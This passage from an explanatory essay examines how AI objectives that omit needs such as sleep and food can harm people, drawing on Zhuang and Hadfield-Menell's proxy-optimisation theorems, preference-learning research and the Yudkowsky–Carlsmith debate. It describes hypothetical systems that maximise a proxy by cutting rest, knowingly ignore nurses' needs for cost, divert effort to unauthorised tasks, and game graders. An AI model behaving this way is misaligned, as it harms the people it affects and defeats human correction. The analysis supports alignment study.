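- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up more resources.
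- Each attribute has a minimum, b, below which it can't fall.
- The proxy objective covers only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. It is continuous and rises with each attribute it covers.
- The system changes the world gradually and keeps going until it has pushed the proxy objective as high as it can go, or without limit if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy objective is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose sleep were missing from the objective and still above its minimum. Cutting sleep slightly would free resources that the system could spend on something the objective includes. The proxy score could still rise, so the process hadn't settled.

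Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't find this surprising, and they point out that the final state may not be bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it must be. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and give people at least some level of welfare u, ignoring the minimums. If this set is compact for every u, then for any incomplete proxy objective of the kind described, any missing attribute and any u, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's minimum is below it, optimisation ends with welfare no higher than u. (If the proxy score keeps fluctuating instead of settling, welfare may also fluctuate, but it keeps returning to u or lower.) The converse also holds, so if the set isn't compact for some u, this guarantee of harm fails.

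"Compact" here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Roughly, if someone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is impossible or worse than u. This is usually true when each attribute has diminishing returns. It would be false if an extra hour of work were always worth exactly as much as the hour of sleep it replaced, because a system could then keep trading sleep for work without reducing anyone's welfare.

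### A schedule that leaves out sleep

Suppose a program schedules a student's day. Meals, travel and other fixed commitments take eight hours, which leaves 16 for work, friends and sleep. Each of these earns a score that rises by one point whenever its hours double. One hour scores 0, two hours score 1, four score 2 and eight score 3, while half an hour scores -1. Sleep counts double in the student's welfare:

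welfare = achievement + friendship + 2 × rest

The program's objective is only the sum of achievement and friendship. At the start, the student works for four hours, sees friends for two, sleeps for eight and wastes two.

| Hours of work | Hours with friends | Hours of sleep | Proxy score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4.64 | 9.81 |
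| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.17 | 9.17 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.61 | 7.61 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 5.81 | 5.81 |

The first change moves the wasted hours to time with friends, and both scores rise. The resulting schedule is the best possible for the student. But the program can still raise its own score, and it can now find more time only by cutting sleep. At first this does little harm. Cutting sleep from eight hours to six lowers the student's welfare by 0.19 points, but cutting it from two hours to one lowers it by 1.80.

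The student's final welfare depends on the minimum amount of sleep. If the student can't help sleeping for four hours, welfare ends at 9.17, which is still slightly better than with no program. With a minimum of two hours, it ends at 7.61. If the program could cut sleep to six minutes, welfare would be -0.66, and at one minute it would be -5.82. This example meets the conditions of the second theorem, so for any level of welfare, there is a minimum low enough to let the program push welfare below that level.

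People have some protection against a schedule that omits sleep, because an exhausted body eventually falls asleep on its own. But the body can't feed itself, so they have no similar protection if the schedule leaves no time for food.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends posts. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers leave them out of the objective. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. It also eventually falls for every other pair the designers might choose.

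The loss in this case is limited if no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5, and a system that fully optimises revenue and engagement ends with a total of about 14.1. That loss is serious but far smaller than the student's, so the theorem doesn't imply that every omission is disastrous. An omission is most dangerous when the missing attribute can fall very far and people can't make up for its loss with something else, as is broadly true of food, water and air.

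### If people can correct the objective

All this assumes the objective never changes. A student with this schedule would presumably complain within days, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can make a large difference.

Corrections can't help against the worst imaginable system, which might do enormous damage in an instant for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But suppose the system is efficient, meaning it cuts a missing attribute only to free resources for something in its objective. Its users can then make progress in small steps by always including in the objective the attributes they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much users care about an attribute by how much welfare rises for each unit of resources devoted to it.

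In the student's best schedule, one more hour of sleep is worth about the same as one more hour with friends. Once sleep has fallen to four hours and time with friends has risen to six, a little extra sleep is worth three times as much as the same extra time with friends. If asked what mattered most, the student would say sleep. Maslow's point about satisfied wants helps the student here, because reporting bias should be weakest when a need is most urgent.

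The guarantee holds only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their corrections. It also requires that the person suffering be the one who gives the corrections. This is true of the student, who can complain to the program, but the nurses may have to complain to a manager who is pleased with the savings.

The other remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the system to change anything left out of its objective. The scheduling program could then use the two wasted hours but not change the time set aside for sleep, and it would stop at the best schedule. They acknowledge that such a system is hard to build, because it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

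Russell expects a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences to be careful in a similar way, and generally to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. How careful it is depends on its starting estimate. Suppose the scheduling program gives equal probability to sleep counting double, as it really does, and to sleep not mattering at all. If it can't learn more, its best choice is to use the average and count sleep once, which gives the student 5 hours and 20 minutes. If it gives only a 5% probability to sleep mattering, the student gets about 46 minutes. Russell's machines could normally learn more by asking or watching, but a program that was nearly certain that sleep didn't matter would have little reason to ask.

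### Needs that are unknown, underweighted or ignored

A system's decisions can leave out a need for three reasons. The system may have no information about the need, it may have the information but give it too little weight, or it may represent both the need and its importance accurately but pursue something else. These failures would look quite different in the hospital rota example.

| Failure | What the hospital would see | Could reporting bias cause it? |
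|---|---|---|
| The need is unknown | Asked directly, the system gives a wrong answer about how much sleep adults need | Yes, if text contains almost no trace of the need |
| The need is underweighted | It gives the right answer but accepts six hours between shifts to save a small sum | Yes |
| The need is known but not cared about | It explains correctly why rest should outweigh the saving, then produces the cheap rota anyway because its objective is cost | Not directly |

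The evidence now suggests that models are unlikely to be ignorant of the main basic drives. Large models can recover facts that writers seldom state, and the models tested with MotiveBench did best on physiological needs. Models are more plausibly ignorant of needs and effects that nobody has written about, such as the body values Miller describes that medicine hasn't discovered yet, or effects of hunger that people don't notice in themselves.

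Reporting bias could more easily cause underweighting, because text probably contains little evidence of what people give up for sleep on an ordinary day. Wu and Shi found a related problem with hostility, which is not a basic drive. A model can recognise it but seldom mentions it without a cue.

If the program gives sleep half the correct weight, counting it once instead of twice, the student gets 5 hours and 20 minutes of sleep, and welfare falls only from 10 to 9.66. With a quarter of the correct weight, sleep falls to 3 hours and 12 minutes and welfare to 8.71. That schedule is miserable, but even a small weight eventually stops the cuts, because each remaining hour is worth more to the program as sleep gets scarcer. With no weight at all, the program cuts sleep to whatever minimum there is.

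*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models a business in much the same way. The AI agent's objective includes both the firm's expected profit and a score from an unauthorised task. The score has diminishing returns, so the agent diverts some of its capacity from useful work but stops when the expected income lost by diverting more would offset the gain in score.

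This reassurance depends on diminishing returns. If each hour of an activity earned the same number of points, the scheduling program would give as much time as it could to the activity with the most points per hour. Undervaluing sleep just enough to rank it below work would then be as bad as omitting it.

Underweighting can also turn into omission. The theorem concerns what the objective includes, and a system may leave out a need even when it has full information about it. Suppose the hospital manager asks a model to write a formula for scoring rotas, and another program then searches millions of rotas for the best score. If the request mentions only wages and staff numbers, the model may write a formula with no term for rest. The model could still answer a question about sleep correctly, but the search program would use only the formula.

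If a system represents the need for sleep accurately but doesn't care about it, a lack of text about sleep can't explain why. What the system cares about depends on its objective and on how training shapes its behaviour. The content of text may still play some part, since Tice and colleagues reduced harmful choices by adding stories about well-behaved AI systems. But those stories worked by describing how AI behaves, not by correcting how often text shows people sleeping.

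### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle the weights

Russell's plan might help, because a machine could correct for a biased training corpus by observing what people do. The student doesn't need to write about sleep if the program can detect when the lights go out. But if the student sleeps four hours a night and divides the other 12 between work and friends before the program takes over, the program still has to work out whether the student wants to sleep so little.

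A perfectly rational student would choose this schedule if sleep had a weight of 2/3. So would a student who gives sleep its full weight of 2 but is impatient, and counts tomorrow's tiredness at a third of its real importance when deciding whether to go to bed. The behaviour reveals only the product:

weight of sleep × patience = 2/3

A single number can't determine two unknowns. For example, a count of articles about plane crashes can't show both how often planes crash and how readily writers report crashes. But the two explanations call for different help, because the rational student would be annoyed by reminders to go to bed, while the impatient one might be grateful for them.

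*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version. It divides a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

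Choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both together, and found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. The student may want nothing and just happen to act this way. The student may want each action for its own sake and always do what is most rewarding at that moment. Or the student may hate each of these actions and always do whatever is least rewarding.

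These explanations are short because they contain little beyond the behaviour itself, which every correct explanation has to reproduce. A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as how strong each bias is and when it appears. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. If someone wants sleep and pursues it fairly well, their behaviour also fits a description in which they want to avoid sleep and are equally bad at avoiding it.

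Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about sensible explanations is a conjecture, which they support with examples instead of a proof. Their simplicity results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Neither point helps an observer much, because choosing such a language would require knowing the sensible explanation in advance.

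People can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that plans people make in advance show what they want better than choices they make late at night. If the student sets a bedtime alarm every evening and then ignores it, this assumption favours impatience as the explanation. But the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

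Text can show whether people regard their own behaviour as a mistake. In the slides for his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell notes that there is vast evidence of both human behaviour and people's attitudes towards it. Someone who writes "I should have gone to bed" is saying that staying up was a mistake, which we couldn't tell from when the lights went out. Text is better evidence of such judgments than behaviour is, although the judgments may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways, and that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A system that learned values from English web text, much of it hosted in the United States, would pick up one set of assumptions more than others.

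The fourth premise therefore has some force even against Russell's plan. Suppose that, after reading, a machine assigns three times as much probability to the student caring little about sleep as to the student being impatient. If both explanations predict four hours of sleep equally well, the odds will still be three to one after a thousand such nights. Observing behaviour would correct the machine's prior about how long people sleep, but not its prior about how much sleep matters to them. The models Liu and colleagues tested also predicted that people would act more rationally than they do, and a value learner with that bias would tend to conclude that tired people don't mind being tired.

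### Understanding human needs and caring about them

Some people think that values are among the easier things to learn from text. *Variance of value*, published on LessWrong, argues that the training data contains vast evidence about what people value in both minor and serious situations. Fiction is especially useful because it contains many emergencies that are rare in life. Any reasonably large base model would therefore already have this information, and post-training would only have to get the assistant to act on it. The piece argues that the main difficulty lies in later training on reasoning tasks, which can reward a model for tricking the program that grades its answers.

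The case is even stronger for basic drives. Imagine that aliens who already understood the chemistry of life on Earth wanted to keep people in a zoo. They would need a handbook on food, water, air, temperature, sleep, disease and company, which would probably fit in a single textbook. Human libraries contain far more than that, from nursing manuals to guides for new parents, and a keeper who cared about the people would look up whatever the handbook left out. It would hardly matter that novelists seldom mention sleep, because the keeper could learn about it from one accurate chapter.

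This is a good answer to the worry that models won't know what people need. It is a less complete answer to how much each need should count against other things people want, since a handbook can explain how to keep someone alive without explaining how to make their life worth living. It can state that adults need at least seven hours of sleep, but not whether a particular mother would rather lose an hour of it to finish a letter to her son. The scheduling program would still do far better with the handbook than with an objective that didn't mention sleep, provided it acted on the handbook.

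Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that last step. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that training on human writing makes human concepts more prominent in a model and makes an AI more likely to care about them. They compare the improvement to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which is far more likely but still astronomically unlikely. Models learn the words "love" and "kindness" because the words help with prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a complicated tangle of machinery drives a model's behaviour, and that caring in exactly the right way is "a narrow target".

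A system that narrowly missed the target for sleep might, for example, end up with a drive to maximise the hours people spend unconscious, which is related to the human concept of sleep but slightly wrong. It could distinguish sedation from what people mean by a good night's rest and still keep them sedated, and more information about insomnia wouldn't change its goal.

In an essay responding to the book, Joe Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which he thinks makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. By contrast, natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison, couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept.

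Carlsmith also questions whether an AI's values need to be exactly right. He grants that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create a world people would find roughly worthless, much as the scheduling program ruins a day by never stopping. He proposes building systems that lack such goals, follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks safe instruction-following could tolerate errors, just as an AI that sorts pictures of cats doesn't have to agree with people about every picture. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems smarter than people if their motives are alien.

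However, safe instruction-following isn't enough to protect people from hunger and tiredness. The system that writes the hospital rota may obey the manager, accept every correction and never seek power, but if the manager forgets about rest, the nurses will still be exhausted. Carlsmith's standard concerns catastrophe, so a system could meet it while routinely neglecting the ordinary needs of people who aren't giving the instructions.

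Evidence about corpora can settle the part of this dispute about how much a model could learn from text about the importance of rest. Researchers could count how often people in the text give tiredness as a reason, and record what they give up for sleep when they do. If everyday examples turned out to be plentiful, the underweighting of rest would need another explanation, such as post-training. But no count could show that a model will act on what it has learned. Testing that requires watching what the model does when protecting someone's sleep means giving up something it gets rewarded for.

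Reporting bias may affect a model's motives as well as its knowledge. Carlsmith's argument relies on models acquiring certain human concepts early, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human data makes such concepts prominent. If prominent concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives, then honesty, which people discuss constantly, may have an advantage over tiredness, which they mostly take for granted. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training two models on the same facts about sleep and giving one of them many more ordinary scenes in which people notice that someone is tired and do something about it. After identical post-training, the researchers would give both models the manager's request for a cheap rota and compare how many hours each one left between shifts.

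## Where else to learn what people need

Besides learning about rest from books and web pages, the system that writes the hospital rota could start from a scientific theory of why people need sleep, study how the hospital scheduled past shifts, monitor the nurses' heart rates, or ask the nurses. Researchers have proposed versions of all four methods, although few had basic drives in mind. Each method also misses something, so these methods help most where they capture what writers leave out.

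### Starting from a theory of motivation

Evolutionary psychology explains behaviour by how it helped people's ancestors survive and have children. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that AI systems use this field to define "human values". Under this definition, human values are the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave people, such as liking flowers, honesty and temperatures around 24°C. Some, such as wanting all the money in the town's banks, serve a person and their close relatives. Others, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else, are compromises that let people live together.

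The essay presents this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI system should predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish to be. The essay's objection to that proposal is that nobody can be sure whether the process would produce a single answer.

An evolutionary definition suits basic drives because it doesn't depend on how often people mention them. Any evolutionary account of human beings has to deal with food, danger, sex and children. It also gives a reason to treat some choices as mistakes, which is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. For example, people evolved to like sugar and fat when both were scarce, and the same liking now gives many of them diabetes.

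But explaining a craving doesn't settle what to do about it. The essay admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer whether an AI system should respect people's taste for sugar or protect them from it. It points out that societies already leave people alone when little is at stake and use warning labels and social pressure when more is. For the hard cases, it falls back on something like Yudkowsky's proposal. Miller's examples of the teenager with anorexia and the dying patient also left open whether to respect a desire or protect the person from it.

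The theory is also weakest on how much weight to give competing needs. According to the essay, evolved moral intuitions give a clear answer about whether AI should kill everyone, but rank many other outcomes only loosely or not at all. Evolution can explain why a nurse needs sleep, but hardly how much the hospital should spend to give her another hour of it. By the essay's own account, much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible "just-so" hypotheses, which are much easier to propose than to test. Its proposal is a starting point for research, and finishing that research would mean more or less solving the field.

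Commenters on the essay objected that human values conflict with each other, and that copying them wouldn't make an AI system safe because they include ambition and dominance. Deriving values from evolution also favours loyalty to one's own tribe, while concern for everyone is "a late and strange development". The author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share, and that a well-designed AI system would protect people's lives without itself wanting to survive. The author also argued that in a world of nuclear-armed alliances it is wise to treat the whole species as one tribe. This is sensible advice, but it comes from thinking about the modern world rather than from our evolved instincts.

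The objection is weaker for hunger than for politics, because everyone needs to eat. But it applies again when food is scarce and somebody has to decide who eats first.

People also disagree about how much evolution specifies human values. *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, an online comment, claims that people learn their values from fairly simple signals and that genes don't fix them in detail. Its writer expects to find most evolutionary psychology implausible, but admits to not having read much of it.

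In Sotala's account, too, genes shape values through a good deal of learning. It borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or program learns from rewards. A reward is what the learner gets at the moment, while the value of a situation is the reward it can expect from then on. To someone who has just eaten, a full kitchen is no more rewarding than an empty one, but it has a higher value because it will lead to dinner. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that the brain has come to associate with reward, so that just thinking of them feels good or bad. The feeling can spread from one concept to another, so someone who was assaulted on a particular street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again.

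These feelings also change with the state of the body. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before tasting it in that state. A value learner designed on these lines would vary the weight it gives to hunger. It would first work out what rewards a particular person, including food and the absence of pain, and then which concepts have acquired good or bad feelings. The first step would include basic drives whether or not anyone had written about them. However, Sotala says the account is still too vague to make new predictions, so nobody has tested it.

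Language may shape values even more than this suggests. Once people have enough food, water and shelter, their bodies give them fewer strong signals about what to do, and they rely on ideas such as duty, success and fairness. They learn these ideas mostly from other people's words, and come to attach feelings to them through praise and blame. If most human values form this way, text contains more of what matters than people worried about missing drives assume, because a language model learns the same ideas from similar material.

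This account is speculative, and it helps least with the drives at issue here. Hunger and thirst are exceptions to it, because the body enforces them directly. Someone who is neither hungry nor cold may still have other strong unlearned drives, such as a desire for status. And the values people put into words may be the ones that spread easily, which aren't necessarily the ones people live by.

### Needs that leave traces in the world

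People change their surroundings to suit themselves, so a room contains evidence of what its occupants want even if they never say it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Like the scheduling program with no term for sleep in its objective, a robot that follows this instruction literally has no reason to spare the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still whole, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

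The algorithm describes the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight for how much Alice likes or dislikes it. It then considers every series of actions that could have led to the room as it now is:

probability of the present room, given the weights = sum of the probabilities of all histories that end in that room, given the weights

It searches for the weights that make the room's current state most probable. It assumes that Alice chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better.

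Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the convenient routes go over the vase. The chance that the vase would still be whole is about one in a thousand if she didn't care about it and close to certain if she did, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares. The robot learns little about whether she likes walking on the carpets, because the room would look the same either way. It then adds what it has inferred to the instruction it received, with a setting that controls how much the instruction counts.

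Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided the vase, and when it found two apples in a basket near some trees, it picked more without being told to. A simpler robot that tried to keep everything as it was immediately broke a moving toy train to stop it. The new algorithm failed in a room where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have stayed intact there even if she didn't care about it, so the robot had no evidence that she did and walked over it.

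The same reasoning applies to real homes, though the researchers didn't study them. A bed takes up floor space that people pay for all day and mostly use at night. A fridge runs overnight so that there is milk at breakfast. A lock on the front door suggests that the people inside worry about intruders, even if they have never had a burglary and would never write about being afraid. Locks may be especially useful evidence because people write so little about ordinary fear. All these things also show the money or space people give up for a need on an ordinary day, which text seems to contain too little about. Pictures of homes might help fill that gap, just as pictures helped models learn colours.

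The reasoning can also go wrong. The landlord may have fitted the lock because an insurer demanded it. A nearly empty fridge may belong to someone who eats out, or to someone who can't afford food. In the apple test, the algorithm did worse when it assumed that Alice had been at work for much longer than she had, because two apples then suggested that she didn't much want apples. A robot that found a single tin in a poor family's cupboard could likewise conclude that the family didn't much want food.

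The hospital's old rotas are also evidence of what people need. If no nurse has ever had less than eleven hours between shifts, the system can infer that somebody thought that much rest was important. But if managers have overworked the nurses for years, it will learn that six hours between shifts is normal. Existing arrangements reflect the wishes of whoever had the power to make them, and the people who go without food or rest usually had little of that power.

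Some needs leave no trace because nobody has to do anything to meet them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the air to contain oxygen, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because people didn't put the oxygen there. Breathing, the standard example of what writers leave out, would be missing from this evidence too.

The method is also far from working in a real kitchen. It needed complete knowledge of how each simulated room worked and a list of features that the researchers had written by hand. If the list had left out broken vases, the robot could not have learned to protect them. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced parts of this with learned components and reproduced a particular skill in a physics simulation from a single snapshot. But the snapshot came from a program that already performed the skill as well as possible,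 while the state of a home reflects the actions of people who are tired, careless or short of money.

### Measuring behaviour and bodies

Measuring a nurse's sleep is a more direct way to find out that she is exhausted. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to simulate people with language models and concludes that the models still differ too much from real people. One remedy it proposes is better data. Wearable sensors could record heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, motion trackers could follow daily routines, and other sensors could measure the light, noise and temperature around a person.

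Such records could reveal effects of hunger that people don't notice and so never write about. For example, researchers could compare when people last ate with how they treated their colleagues that afternoon. Wang and colleagues don't test whether sensor data makes models more accurate, so for now this is only a reasonable hope. The readings would also need interpreting, because a fast heartbeat can come from fear, climbing stairs or coffee. The easiest way to find out which is to ask the person.

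Better measurement also doesn't solve the problem that people often do things they would rather not do. Sotala gives the example of drug addicts who want a drug but also want to stop wanting it. Another example is a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray anyway and end up with two treats instead of five. An observer who trusted behaviour alone would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

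Wanting something and liking it depend on different brain processes, and a treatment can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala tentatively proposes that a value learner should mostly go by what people like, since wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. By this rule, a sensor that detected a smoker's craving would be measuring the wrong thing. But the rule may not suit every basic drive. A frightened person badly wants to get away, and whether they like running has nothing to do with how much their safety matters.

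Circumstances can distort behaviour as much as addiction does. A nurse may sleep five hours a night because she has a second job and a baby. Her wristband would record the five hours accurately, but a system that treated them as her choice would infer that she needs little rest. Social pressure can also distort behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that people often act against their own preferences to protect their reputation.

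One way around this is to watch what people do when a constraint goes away. If the nurse sleeps nine hours whenever her mother takes the baby, the five hours were probably not what she wanted. Some of the extra sleep will be catching up, so nine hours would overstate what she normally needs, but even a rough figure from such nights would be better evidence than a year of ordinary ones. However, the people under the heaviest constraints get the fewest such nights.

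Wearable sensors also raise privacy concerns, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to obtain proper consent and keep the data secure. In a hospital, the readings that show who is too tired to work safely might also show who is pregnant or drinking heavily, and a nurse may not feel free to refuse if her manager asks. If some people do refuse, the data will describe only those who don't mind being watched. Data from people who bought their own smartwatches will also leave out anyone who can't afford one, so the hunger of poor people could again go unrecorded.

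### Asking people to state the obvious

If people leave things out because they think everyone knows them, researchers can ask for those things directly. The builders of Cyc wrote such knowledge down themselves, while crowdsourced collections gather it from large numbers of volunteers or paid workers. Asking worked when Kamath and colleagues had captioners say what was missing from a photograph.

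The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the question. Cyc's builders presumably never thought to tell it about ordinary people born before 1900, just as the makers of a training set might not think of Soares's smiling dolls. People also can't state what they don't know, including most of what goes on in their own bodies.

General statements such as "people get hungry" would add almost nothing, since current large language models can already supply them. Answers about particular cases would be more useful. Researchers could ask people what they last gave up in order to sleep, why they left the last party they went to, or what they would skip if they had an hour less in the day. They would need to ask people who were hungry or tired at the time, because someone who has just had lunch may give food too little weight. Maslow noticed the same tendency in people who have never gone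 without food.

### What human feedback contains

Companies already collect people's judgments on a large scale as ratings for post-training. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which values appear in three public post-training datasets. In the first, from Anthropic, raters chose the better of two replies in each conversation. The second contains questions and answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The third, Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, pairs instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote, so it isn't really human feedback.

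The Purdue University team drew up a list of seven kinds of value from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy and ethics. Five researchers then labelled each of 6,501 items from the Anthropic dataset with its main value. On a trial set of 200, their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

| Value | Share of the labelled items | Example of a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
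| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | Help with robbing a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | An insult about an ethnic group |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | How to feel at ease around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | The fastest way to lose ten pounds |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | Why it is wrong to hit a dog |

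The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and ran it on all three datasets. The two knowledge categories together made up about 66% of the preferred replies in the Anthropic data, 84% in WebGPT and 93% in Alpaca. Justice and rights made up 1.8%, 0.04% and 0.2%, respectively. Obi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn how a value applies in varied situations from so few examples.

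The 6% figure for well-being can't be read as another case of basic needs being neglected, because each item received only one label, and that label often reflects the form of the request more than the need behind it. In the table, asking where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, although the person asking wants to stay healthy. The team's description of that category also includes asking for a recipe that uses what is in the fridge, even though the team lists "nourishment" under well-being. Hunger and illness could therefore be common in this data without appearing in the results.

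The study also can't show which values the raters rewarded. In the Anthropic data, wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.8% of the replies that raters chose and 33.7% of those they rejected. Justice and rights accounted for 1.8% of both. Post-training depends on the difference between chosen and rejected replies, which is almost zero by this measure. This is probably because both replies answer the same user, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each text, which may often have included little of the reply. The percentages are best understood as a record of what people ask chatbots about.

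The labels for well-being are also among the least reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.65 for well-being and 0.63 for empathy, compared with more than 0.8 for every other category. The list of values came mainly from Western philosophy. Ike Obi, the study's lead researcher, says in The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025) that the companies may no longer be using these versions of the data.

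Even so, the study points to a limit of feedback, because people rarely ask a chatbot about a need they have forgotten. A rater can object to a manager's request for a cheap rota only if the collection includes such a request, and even then the rater is probably sitting comfortably at a desk and won't have to work the shifts.

Researchers could collect feedback to find out how much a need matters to people, which is hard to learn from text, theory or sensors. They could write requests that depend on a need without mentioning it, show two answers to each, and have people with that need choose between them. For example, nurses who had worked both kinds of rota could compare one with eleven hours between shifts and one with eight hours and higher pay. If they typically gave up the longer break only for at least £30 more per shift, each of the three extra hours would be worth about £10 to them.

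A nurse in debt would accept less than £30 even though rest does her just as much good. The researchers would have to compare nurses with different incomes, or ask them to choose between more rest and a non-monetary benefit such as a shorter commute. They would also need to find nurses who had already left because of the hours, since a survey of current staff would miss the people who minded most.
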